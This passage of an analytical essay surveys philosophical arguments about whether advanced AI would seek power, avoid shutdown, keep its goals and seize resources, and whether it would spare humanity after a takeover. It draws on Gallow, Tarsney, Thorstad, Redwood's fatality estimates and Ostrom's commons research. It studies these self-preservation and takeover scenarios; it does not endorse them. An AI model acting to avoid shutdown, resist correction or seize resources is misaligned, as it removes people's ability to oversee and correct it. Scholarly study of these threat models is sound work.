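In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires would be drawn at random, and works out what it would then do. The agent assigns a value to each possible history of the world. Nobody has reason to expect it to value one history more than another, and learning the value of one doesn't help predict the value of the rest. Because the agent values whole histories, it can care about how it gets a result as well as the result itself.

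On these assumptions, any two plans are equally likely to be the better one, so a plan to take over the world is as likely to lose to a plan to spend eternity gardening as to beat it. With three or more plans, Gallow finds some modest biases, including one towards plans that leave less to chance. A plan with many possible results is worth their average, which is usually middling, so it is less likely to be the best on offer than a plan with one certain result, whose value could be very high. In one illustration, three plans that leave different amounts to chance have a 38, 33 and 29 per cent probability of being chosen.

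Agents are also biased towards keeping their desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and then choose between two prizes, or change its desires so that it will certainly choose the first prize. Keeping them is better if either of the two histories that could follow is worth more, by the agent's present desires, than the history that follows from changing them. If all three values come from the same distribution, this has a two in three chance of being true.

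Finally, the agent tends to prefer choices that lead to further choices, as at the fork. Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival or resources. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. All but one of its possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent that was equally likely to adopt any of them would probably play. Becoming cleverer may also leave more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what its cleverer self will decide.

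Gallow also objects to Bostrom's inference from what would be useful to agents to what they will pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail.

A reader of an early draft replied that none of the examples includes an action like acquiring resources or inventing better technology. The reader added that comparing complete plans in pairs is the wrong test, because two particular plans can be equally likely to be better even if nearly all the best plans start the same way.

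Ten light switches can illustrate this. They are all off, and the agent wants one particular pattern of on and off, with all 1,024 patterns equally likely. It has four turns. On each turn it can flip one switch, or it can use the turn to build a tool that lets it flip up to three switches on each later turn. It can produce 386 of the patterns without the tool and 1,023 with it, so 62 per cent of the possible goals require the tool.

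The agent might also care whether it used a tool. Suppose it gives an independent random value to each of the 1,409 combinations of pattern and method that it can reach. The probability that the best combination involves the tool is then 1,023/1,409, or about 73 per cent.

That seems a good answer to the claim that random desires don't support acquiring resources. But it relies on the same bias towards having more options that Gallow had already found, and it leaves out complications, since the tool always works, takes only one turn and belongs to nobody. If the tool might explode, or if somebody would fight to keep it, the bias against leaving things to chance would count against acquiring it. The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how often gathering resources is like building the tool rather than playing Russian roulette.

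### When power can't rank the options

"Power" may also be too vague a term to base predictions on. If it means the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up, it is useful by definition, but Gallow points out that birthday candles are useful in the same sense if one can get them without giving anything up.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power without reference to what the agent wants. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent that maximises expected utility and has random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would even accept some small risk to get it. Tarsney thinks all-purpose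 resources such as money and energy come close to widening the range this way, though only with a good deal of idealisation.

Most real choices involve giving something up, and then it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can have either a veto or a boost. The veto lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster should choose the veto, because the boost would leave a 1/6 chance of that disaster. An agent that would be happy with only one outcome should choose the boost, because it gives a 1/2 chance of that outcome and the veto gives only 1/3.

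Which option most agents would choose therefore depends on how hard they are to please. Tarsney proves that, as a result, any definition of power that ignores the agents' goals will leave some options unranked or will sometimes predict the wrong choice.

The problem largely disappears for an agent that could get almost unlimited power, because it could then make nearly any outcome nearly certain and so do nearly as well as possible by any goal's standards. Such an opportunity would tempt most agents unless they would have to give up a lot to take it or already expected to get most of what they wanted. But Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence in a world with many powerful agents, because nobody there could hope for absolute power, and trying to get more power would be risky and would rule out other attractive options, such as a quiet life.

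So this mathematics, like Bostrom's case for unlimited resource-gathering, supports the forecast about a lone superintelligence much better than the forecast about a crowd.

One agent's power also doesn't have to come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza. Sunlight is different, because a collector that absorbs it leaves none for whatever is behind it. The conflict in Yudkowsky's argument comes from this physical fact, which a theorem about power in general doesn't include.

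### How much power, and whose goals?

An agent could want more power without wanting enough to endanger anyone. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than the usual one, namely that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

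A common argument for the stronger claim is that training will produce AIs with the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that nearly any AI will have goals that are slightly wrong, and that this is harmless if, for example, the AI cares a little too much about whether people drink green tea. A catastrophe requires goals that are wrong in a particular way, with the AI either giving far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people or valuing something else enough to outweigh that harm.

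Researchers have seen training go wrong. In one experiment, an agent that was supposed to use keys to open chests learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad thinks more capable systems are less likely to make such mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o, when told to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is evidence that the model could recognise a terrible interpretation of its instructions when somebody pointed it out, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do during a long task if nobody asked.

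Thorstad makes several objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. The simplest is that the theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown, and an agent might avoid shutdown so that it can go on saving whales. It takes a further argument to get from avoiding shutdown to seizing resources, and Turner and colleagues don't supply one.

Another objection is that the count depends on how the modeller chooses to divide the world into states. Suppose that the left-hand road at the fork led to 100 connected rooms, each a harmless place to count sheep. An agent with random rewards would then go right with a probability of 3/103, or about 3 per cent. If the counting argument were sound, developers could make AIs safe by telling them about the rooms. Thorstad calls a larger version of this place Dreamland. The trick seems unlikely to work, because a sophisticated agent would realise that the rooms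 were much the same. But if adding rooms shouldn't change the prediction, it is unclear why modelling shutdown as a single state should make it unattractive.

Someone could reply that the futures open to a running AI differ in ways that matter for many goals, while the rooms don't. This is plausible and probably explains why the original result seems right. However, it relies on a judgement about which differences are likely to matter, and the theorems were supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

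Thorstad's most important objection is that rearranging an agent's values doesn't tell us much about the agent. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two numbers changed places, but that doesn't mean this person only narrowly escaped being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime but doesn't make the person any more likely to be a criminal. Upbringing made some values much more likely than others, and training could do the same for an AI. Turner and colleagues allow for something like this, noting that some of the rearranged goals may be more likely than others to occur in practice.

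Thorstad's earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, considers a wider group of theorems, including one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares. The objection about rearranged values doesn't affect that theorem, which doesn't involve counting possible goals. The theorem assumes an agent that cares little or nothing about a region and shows what the agent would do there. The model can't be used to estimate how likely companies are to build such an agent.

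### Does selection escape the criticisms?

An argument from selection starts with whatever systems exist, so it doesn't need to assume that goals are drawn at random. Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, draws a related distinction between two ways an AI's preferences might become consistent. The agent could have an incentive to reform its own preferences, or incentives could shape the process that produces agents, whether through deliberate design or selection for success.

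Adding selection to the argument mainly means that it hardly matters how many goals favour gathering resources. Suppose one system in 100 gathers more than its task requires, and such systems leave 10 per cent more copies than the others in each generation. They will make up half of all systems after about 48 generations. If they start as one in 1,000, it takes about 72. So even if the critics are right and most goals don't lead to resource-gathering, resource-gathering systems may still become common, but later.

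Gallow's own mathematics suggests that some agents would gather resources from the start. If desires are random and an agent has four possible acts, it has at least a 12.5 per cent chance of choosing any particular one. Random desires could therefore make resource-gathering uncommon, but not eliminate it as long as it was one of a few options.

Selection also avoids the need for Thorstad's strong claim about catastrophe. Like the farmers with their wells, each system could seek only a little more than it has, and none would have to treat the disempowerment of humanity as acceptable. The systems don't have to maximise expected utility either. Tarsney doubts that optimisation would eliminate agents that don't, but a crude habit of taking more could spread whether or not it did.

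But the argument has to assume that systems that take more resources are copied more. If customers disliked systems that ran up large bills, gatherers might leave 10 per cent fewer copies than the others. Over the same 48 generations, they would fall from one in 100 to about one in 16,000. Selection would then produce restraint as reliably as it produced resource capture in the first case, and we cannot predict which will happen from any theorem about goals.

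Training is a form of selection, and developers use it to remove behaviour they don't want. Thorstad's point about upbringing therefore applies here too, as a claim about what developers notice and penalise. Resource-gathering can spread only if it brings some advantage that developers approve of or fail to see, and if it survives when they retrain or replace a model. A company that built every model from scratch could stop the habit passing from one model to the next, unless the new training rewarded it again.

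Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, but they do train a single system on many different tasks, which is a reason to think that training would often favour gathering resources. If a developer trained a system to produce all 1,024 patterns of switches, it would need the tool for 62 per cent of them, while any particular pattern would be the target less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Training would therefore reinforce building the tool far more than producing any one pattern. On this reading, the counting arguments are about the tasks people set, which researchers can examine, so nobody has to guess what the system wants.

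What the system learned would still depend on the details of those tasks. If the tool belonged to someone else and the developer penalised taking it without permission, the system could also learn not to do that. We can't tell from the counting argument which lesson the system would follow if a task was impossible without the tool and nobody seemed to be watching.

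## Would an indifferent system leave people a small share?

Even a system that gathers every resource it can use might leave people enough to live on. Earth receives only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and Yudkowsky's third premise is that a system indifferent to people won't give up even that much. Critics have offered three reasons to doubt this premise. People might be able to pay an indifferent system for their sunlight, or it might respect their property so that other systems will respect its own. The system might also care about people very slightly, in which case it isn't indifferent.

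### Paying for sunlight

Yudkowsky's essay on the Sun, which MIRI published, uses two imaginary countries to test the hope that an indifferent system would trade with people. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns | Total work without trade | Total work with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
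| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both countries save time, although Freedonia is faster at making everything. In the time each country takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns but Sylvania could make only 1.5. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns per hot dog, which economists call a comparative advantage in hot dogs. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog benefits both sides, and here the price is 2.

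The example shows that Freedonia does better by trading with Sylvania than by ignoring it, but not that it does better by trading than by taking Sylvania's land. Suppose Freedonia has plenty of workers but is short of land. In the 45 hours that the Sylvanians spend making 45 hot dogs, Freedonians on the same land could make 75. Freedonia currently gets 15 of the 45 in exchange for 30 buns, so it would gain from conquest unless the fighting used up the difference. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of America, where the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the newcomers than their land.

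Freedonia might not have workers to spare, because human populations grow slowly. But anyone with enough chips and electricity can copy AI workers. Land and energy then become the scarce resources, and people need those too. Crops usually turn less than 1 per cent of the sunlight they receive into food, so feeding a 100-watt human body takes at least 10 kilowatts of sunlight. Solar panels on the same land could turn about a fifth of that into electricity, or 2 kilowatts. A person would be worth the land to the AI only if they did something for it that it couldn't do better with that electricity.

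The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein are more hopeful. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that people could keep a comparative advantage long after AI becomes better at every task. When Goldstein shared the paper online, Salib gave the example of an AI that wants to find prime numbers and is short of chips. It might use every chip for primes and pay people, perhaps in vaccines that cost it almost nothing to make, to look after its servers. But he accepted that "we may be doomed" if the AI needs more power and the cheapest way to get it is to cover Earth in solar panels.

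Yudkowsky also points out that a seller has to be the cheapest supplier. Arnault won't pay $77 for a stranger's cookie if he can buy the same cookie in a shop. Soares goes further in *But why would the AI kill us?*, arguing that a sufficiently capable AI will stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

Trade could therefore protect people for as long as AI systems need them to run power stations or mend machines. That need might last for some time, but trade offers no protection against a superintelligence that has its own factories.

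### Caring very slightly

Soares's essay is about an AI with no concern for people. In a comment on it, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that sparing people would take so few resources that even a tiny amount of concern would be enough to make an AI do it. He guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Most of the loss from sparing them would come from delay, because an AI that kept Earth habitable while it built up its industry might expand about a month later. If it would otherwise use its resources for ten billion years, that month is one part in 120 billion.

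An AI will keep people alive if it is willing to give up a larger fraction of its resources than doing so requires. If it requires a billionth, an AI willing to give up a millionth would give up a thousand times more than needed. Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that to protect the environment or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

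This is consistent with Yudkowsky's point about Arnault, since both sides agree that the outcome depends on whether the owner wants to spend the money. They disagree about how likely an AI is to want people to survive.

Soares replies that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. This seems too strong, because an AI would need to get far fewer things right to dislike killing people than to be trusted with the whole future.

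In his other, more troubling reply, Soares says it is moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects it to make what it sees as improvements. People who set out to preserve a wilderness might also decide to end the suffering of the animals in it, after which it would hardly be a wilderness. An AI might similarly replace people with a version of humanity it liked better, which Soares would count as killing them.

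An AI that cared about the people already alive might still not care about Earth. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) estimates that preserving the planet would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Keeping people alive in a shelter while industry boiled the oceans would take even less, and scanning their brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth. An AI that cared less about people would therefore preserve less of their present lives, and Yudkowsky could be right about the sunlight even if everyone survived.

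People might build a rival superintelligence, and Soares argues that killing them would be easier than watching them. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that an AI society could assign several superintelligent guards to every person without using many more resources than it already used to keep that person alive. This is a good answer if the AI has already won, but a weaker AI might not have guards to spare.

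Redwood Research estimates about an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that such a motivation wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be unwilling to accept a month's delay, for example, or might never act on such a minor priority. Including deaths from the takeover itself, Redwood expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs seize power, and estimates about a 25 per cent chance of extinction.

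One reader of Redwood's estimates agreed with the reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The reader imagined an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from eight million stars, so it would delay its expansion to save them. But it might never give them a star of their own if a star in human hands was worth only ten points to it.

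A disagreement between 85 and 15 per cent is hard to settle. Some of Soares's readers thought today's language models were encouraging, because training has made them favour considerate answers. Soares replied that a model can predict what a caring person would say without caring in the same way. Even if the models do care, nobody has seen whether that concern would last in a far more capable system.

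### Respecting property

Hanson has long argued that people should worry less about what AIs value and more about whether they obey the law. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares the future to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees don't need the locals to share their values or hire them, as long as nobody steals their savings. If AIs kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, he thinks people could live comfortably on income from what they owned.

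*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* explains why powerful AIs might obey such a law. In effect, law is a promise by a large majority to side with whoever is attacked. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit most of the powerful without being reported and punished. Each recruit also has to consider that a successful robbery would make the next one easier to organise, and that they might be its victim.

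Suppose people own 1 per cent of all wealth, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what they already have. Each AI becomes about 1 per cent richer. If the seizure sets a precedent that gives each AI more than a 1 per cent chance of losing everything later, the AIs would on average have done better to leave people alone. If people owned only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of all wealth, a risk of one in 2.2 billion would be enough to deter the AIs. Owning little is a weakness in trade, but here it makes people safer because the AIs would gain less by taking what they have.

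But an AI would be deterred only if it thought the precedent applied to AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that he will steal from his neighbours. AIs could likewise respect one another's property while taking ours. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* describes the same danger, since a clear line between victims and everyone else makes a robbery look like a special case. It recommends blurring the line by putting people and AIs under the same laws, and expresses hope for a wide range of machines and human-machine mixtures.

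Salib and Goldstein propose to put people and AIs under the same private law by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. At present, a company can shut down or retrain an AI that pursues the wrong goals, and the law will support the company. They model this as a game in which people and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. If neither attacks, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

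Contracts add a series of small exchanges, each worth 3 to both sides, which continue until somebody attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience and say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. That is true only up to a point. If an AI values each exchange at a fraction d less than the one before, the whole endless series is worth

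3 ÷ d,

which is more than 5,000 only if d is below 0.06 per cent. With daily exchanges, the AI could discount the future by almost 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace. With yearly exchanges, it would have to be extraordinarily patient. A risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. If there is a one in 1,000 chance after each exchange that the AI will no longer need people, it can expect to gain only 3,000 from trading.

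Trade also does not remove the danger of a war that neither side wants. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. The rights therefore make peace possible but do not ensure it. Salib and Goldstein also admit that the arrangement would eventually fail if human labour lost all its value to AIs, because trade in resources would last only until the AIs had bought the ones they wanted.

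In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi tries to explain why AIs might respect human property without relying on the value of human labour. Americans in the other 49 states could change the constitution and take Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, so people would work and invest less. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave humans' property alone, even if those humans did no work.

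Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, objected that Alaskans are useful and much like other Americans. He argued that AIs that did all the work could cut off only those who did none, so the useful AIs would have nothing to fear. Assadi replied that newer models would eventually make every AI obsolete, so each would want a rule that protected the retired. He also asked why people couldn't be upgraded too, if AIs could avoid obsolescence that way. Filan thought upgrades would probably be much easier for software than for a brain.

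*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* gives another reason AIs might not fear a precedent. They could share improvements, so they would all use resources about equally well and gain little by robbing each other. They would gain much more by taking resources from people, who would use them far less efficiently. The essay compares this to farmers who took land from nomads, and to English landowners who enclosed common land by force.

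Assadi answers that conquerors have rarely taken everything. Some Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands throughout British rule. In an interview with Filan, he describes a Mongol plan to kill the Chinese and turn their land into pasture, which the Mongols dropped when the adviser Yelü Chucai suggested taxing them instead. But the Chinese were worth taxing only because they worked, so a superintelligence with no use for human labour would not have this reason to spare people.

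Assadi's account of the Cherokees shows another way for property rights to fail. Thomas Jefferson's government encouraged them to take up modern farming, which needed much less land, so that the United States could have the rest. The Cherokees did so, but settlers moved onto their remaining land anyway. The government failed to stop them, and under Andrew Jackson it broke its treaties and forced the Cherokees out. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes then had little reason to negotiate. He may be right, but that didn't protect the Cherokees, because settlers who each wanted a farm had no reason to consider how their government's broken promises would harm it later.

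### The handicap of sparing Earth

Leaving Earth its sunlight might put a system at a competitive disadvantage, but a simple model suggests the disadvantage would be tiny. Suppose two equal systems grow by reinvesting all their income, except that one leaves 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income for Earth. That system falls behind by about three parts in ten billion each time its rival doubles in size. The rival would have to double 2.2 billion times to become twice as big as the other system, while growing from one watt to the output of every star in the observable universe takes fewer than 200 doublings.

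The result hardly changes if the hole in the collectors has to be large enough to show the whole face of the Sun, which could mean giving up about one part in 70,000 of the light. After 200 doublings, the generous system would be only about 0.2 per cent smaller than its rival, so selection would barely favour the rival. A system that has already spread across the solar system can therefore be generous to Earth without falling far behind, however fierce the competition.

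An indifferent system may not be able to spare a small share for people at the start. Expansion begins on Earth, where the first factories would compete with people for land and power and give off heat that people have to live with. Suppose two systems each start with two units of resources. The first invests both, while the second invests one and sets the other aside for people. After ten doublings, the first has 2,048 units and the second has 1,024, plus the one it set aside. That unit is now less than a thousandth of the second system's resources, but the system is still only half as big as the first. If it had grown to 1,000 units before setting one aside, it would have been just 0.1 per cent behind.

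Delay has a similar effect. If industry doubles every year, a system that starts a month late is always about 6 per cent smaller than it would have been. If industry doubles every month, it is half the size. If two otherwise equal rivals then divided the solar system in proportion to their size, one that had spent a month protecting people would get a third of it instead of half. Christiano thought that conflict of this sort was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. A few days' delay would make almost no difference to what AIs get as a whole, but it could decide which of them wins.

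Competition also weakens the protection that people get from trade, because rival AIs will look for cheaper suppliers and bid up the price of land. It gives AIs a reason to want property laws, but it also means that more of them might break one. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing something from people, and that once one did, others would see less reason to hold back. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would start is about 39 per cent.

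If ten systems each independently had an 85 per cent chance of caring slightly about people, the chance that all ten did would be only about 20 per cent, and one that didn't care might be enough to block Earth's sunlight. But the systems that cared could pay the others to leave a gap. An indifferent system would presumably accept a payment slightly larger than its loss, just as Arnault would presumably accept $78 for something that cost him $77. If the systems that cared owned a thousandth of all wealth, buying Earth's sunlight would cost them about one part in 2.2 million of what they owned. They would need a way to enforce the deal, and they would have to make it before industry on Earth had killed everyone.

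## What could keep competition from deciding the outcome

A payment to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight works only if somebody can enforce the deal, and in all the models of competition, nobody could restrain an operator that kept taking resources. Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between independent parties, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers.

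Each condition would change the commons model, in which an operator gains 2 by taking a unit while the group loses 7. A world government could fine the takers. If it caught all of them, any fine above 2 would remove the incentive to take a unit. If it caught only one in ten, the fine would have to be above 20. The operators could manage without a government if each left a deposit of 3 with someone they all trusted, and lost it by taking a unit. Assadi borrows this idea from a proposal for climate treaties, under which countries would pay in advance so that nobody had to collect fines from cheats afterwards. If defence were strong, each operator could wall off its own tenth of the water, and one that pumped too much would bear the whole loss itself and have no reason to do it.

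Assadi finds it hard to see how people could choose their future without at least one of these conditions. Meeting one would make the choice possible, but competition could still decide the outcome if, for example, a world government let it continue. So the chance that competition decides the future is at least the chance that all three conditions are missing. If each condition independently had a 50 per cent chance of being met, that minimum would be 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. For it to fall below 1 per cent, each condition would need almost an 80 per cent chance, or one would have to be nearly certain. Assadi offers no estimates of his own, and the calculation assumes that neither extinction nor an AI takeover happens first.

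### One power above the rest

No state has ever ruled the whole world, and international bodies mostly can't force anyone to do anything. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are trying to build weapons. Assadi thinks such bodies could grow into a world government, or that a new ideology could produce one as unexpectedly as Islam united the Middle East.

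Conquest is the other possibility, and rapid growth in one country would make it easier. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. A similar acceleration could take a country that starts with 15 per cent, roughly the share of the United States or China, to 95 per cent. Even then, conquest might fail against countries with nuclear weapons, which give North Korea far more influence than its small economy alone would.

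If AI caused the acceleration, the country would also have to stay in control of its AI. Otherwise the new world government would be a superintelligence without rivals, the case where the argument for resource capture is strongest. A government formed by agreement would have to form early, because in the doubling model the growing operator is as big as the other 99 combined after 6.6 years.

### What fishers and farmers have managed

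The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a resource will ruin it unless the state manages it or somebody owns it. Ostrom and colleagues object in *Revisiting the Commons* that this treats the users as trapped in a situation they can't change. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, changed their situation in the 1970s by limiting the number of licences and dividing the fishing ground into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats didn't interfere with each other. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved along by one every day, so everybody got a turn at the best places. The fishers policed this themselves, and anyone who cheated would have had to take a spot that another fisher was on the way to.

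Alanya is one of many such cases. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and found enough detail to compare 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Thirty-three of the fishing groups had made informal rules about who could fish where and how. Of the 25 farmer-run irrigation systems, 18 performed well, a better record than the government-run systems had.

In one laboratory experiment, eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one that paid less as the group put more into it. The group would have earned most by putting 36 tokens into the shared investment. Game theory predicted they would put in 64, and people who couldn't communicate put in even more. In *Beyond Markets and States*, her 2009 Nobel lecture in economics, Ostrom reported that letting people talk reduced the overuse, although nothing forced them to keep their promises.

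Ostrom found that successful communities had such different rules that she gave up looking for particular ones that worked everywhere, and instead identified more general features the communities shared. They clearly defined who could use the resource and where it ended. The rules suited local conditions, and most of the people affected could help to change them. Monitors answered to the users or were users themselves. Penalties started very low and rose for repeat offenders, and there was a quick, cheap way to settle disputes. Governments also let the users make their own rules. A later review of over 100 studies found that about two-thirds supported this list.

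Some of these features would suit AI systems well. They could negotiate quickly, and vast solar collectors would be hard to hide. But a trained model is a file that somebody can copy, so it would be harder to keep track of the users. Limiting each system's energy use would also be useless if one system could split into a thousand, each with its own allowance, so the limit would have to apply to the total energy that all the copies used.

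Speed is a more serious obstacle. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, found that local arrangements have protected resources for centuries in stable communities but often fail when conditions change rapidly. Gentle penalties suit a village where a cheat takes a few extra fish, but a system that doubles every year would grow eightfold during three years of warnings and might by then be too strong to punish.

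The biggest difference is who suffers from overuse. Fishers who empty their own waters lose their livelihood, so they have a reason to agree on limits. AI systems that don't need a habitable Earth could follow every principle on Ostrom's list, share the sunlight fairly among themselves and leave none for people. Her first principle is a clear boundary between users and everyone else, and AI systems could draw that boundary to exclude people.

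### Copying a ruthless rival

People who can't get their rivals to agree to limits might still keep their share by competing just as hard. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with people's) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one and gain about as much influence. The name comes from a proof that the second player in certain board games can't have a winning strategy, because if there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use it.

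The 99 easygoing operators in the doubling model lose out because they stop growing. If all 100 had doubled every year, each would have ended up with 100 units. The 99 could then have left their units unused, or given some to people. Optimising systems would still hold the whole resource, but 99 per cent of it would belong to ones that might spare Earth. Good aims need not put a system at a disadvantage if it can wait to act on them until it has secured its share.

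This requires a time when it is safe to stop competing, so Assadi's third condition matters again. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean could keep hunting and gathering for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Assadi suggests that distance might one day protect whole civilisations too, because the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years. Earth's sunlight is much harder to defend because it crosses 150 million kilometres of open space, where a rival could block it without coming near Earth.

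Strategy-stealing also assumes that people's AI systems work about as well for them as a rival's systems work for it. Wei Dai, replying to Christiano, argued that this shouldn't be the default assumption, because people make mistakes about what they want and an AI that defers to them will act on those mistakes. People also can't copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano replied that the AI could pursue something broader than its owner's immediate instructions, such as gaining influence for the owner to use later. He was more worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, which would increase that AI's share even though nobody had outcompeted them.

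### Growth for its own sake

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the assumption could fail even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. His talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is an arms race, in which both countries would be better off with fewer weapons and so have a reason to negotiate. He is fairly optimistic that better technology will help them. The second problem, a rival that is more competitive because of what it values, is harder to deal with.

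His main example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. An agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips has a reason to conserve material, because it needs it to make them. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Nobody else could match that speed without destroying what they were competing for. A treaty wouldn't help, because the locust likes burning galaxies and would gain nothing by agreeing to stop.

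How much a small advantage in speed matters depends on the distance. Over 1,000 light years at half the speed of light, a 1 per cent advantage gets the locust there 20 years earlier, and it might take everything before anyone else arrived. A 1 per cent advantage in growth rate is worth less around the Sun. Growing from Earth's share of the sunlight to the Sun's whole output takes 31 doublings. Over that period, the locust would become about 24 per cent bigger than an otherwise equal rival, giving it 55 per cent of the total instead of half. A rival that cared about Earth would still have plenty of resources to protect it, unless the locust could turn a modest lead into a victory.

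A lot depends on whether a smaller party can defend itself well enough to survive. Carlsmith says that people often tell him they are confident defenders will have the advantage in space, but he doesn't share their confidence. One reader put the chance that defenders will have the advantage at about 80 per cent, and concluded that ignoring locusts would lose about a fifth of the future's value.

Agents can also be at a disadvantage for less exotic reasons. An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't copy a rival that does both, and one that wants to keep human bodies alive has something fragile to protect. Agents that don't stop to ask whether they are making a mistake may move faster. Carlsmith also suspects that selection would favour agents that came to value growth for its own sake, so ordinary competitors could gradually turn into something like locusts.

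The obvious answer is to stop anyone from creating locusts, or to stop the locusts from growing. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need a lot of this, but he finds it frightening. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A body able to prevent dangerous new values from gaining power could also block any other values it disliked.

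### If the AIs make a deal

Competition might also end because the AIs agree to end it. In a YouTube debate in August 2023, the programmer George Hotz and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether AIs could do this. Hotz predicted endless conflict between AIs and thought they would have easier targets than him, such as Jupiter. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently intelligent agents would find a way to avoid fighting, except where one side could exterminate the other.

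In a prisoner's dilemma, such as Salib and Goldstein's game, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The outcome can change if each side hands the decision to a program and the programs can read each other. Each program might hold back only if it can prove that the other will too. Researchers at MIRI showed that certain idealised programs of this kind can find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Such a program attacks if it finds no proof, as when it meets a program that always attacks, so nobody can exploit it.

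Hotz (2023), in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, wrote that he was 99 per cent sure this was impossible for complex systems in the real world. He expects AIs to remain huge tables of numbers that nobody can prove much about, and he said his source code is the last thing he would give someone he was negotiating with. Assadi has similar doubts, because an AI might understand its own network no better than people understand their brains, and technology may favour deception over openness.

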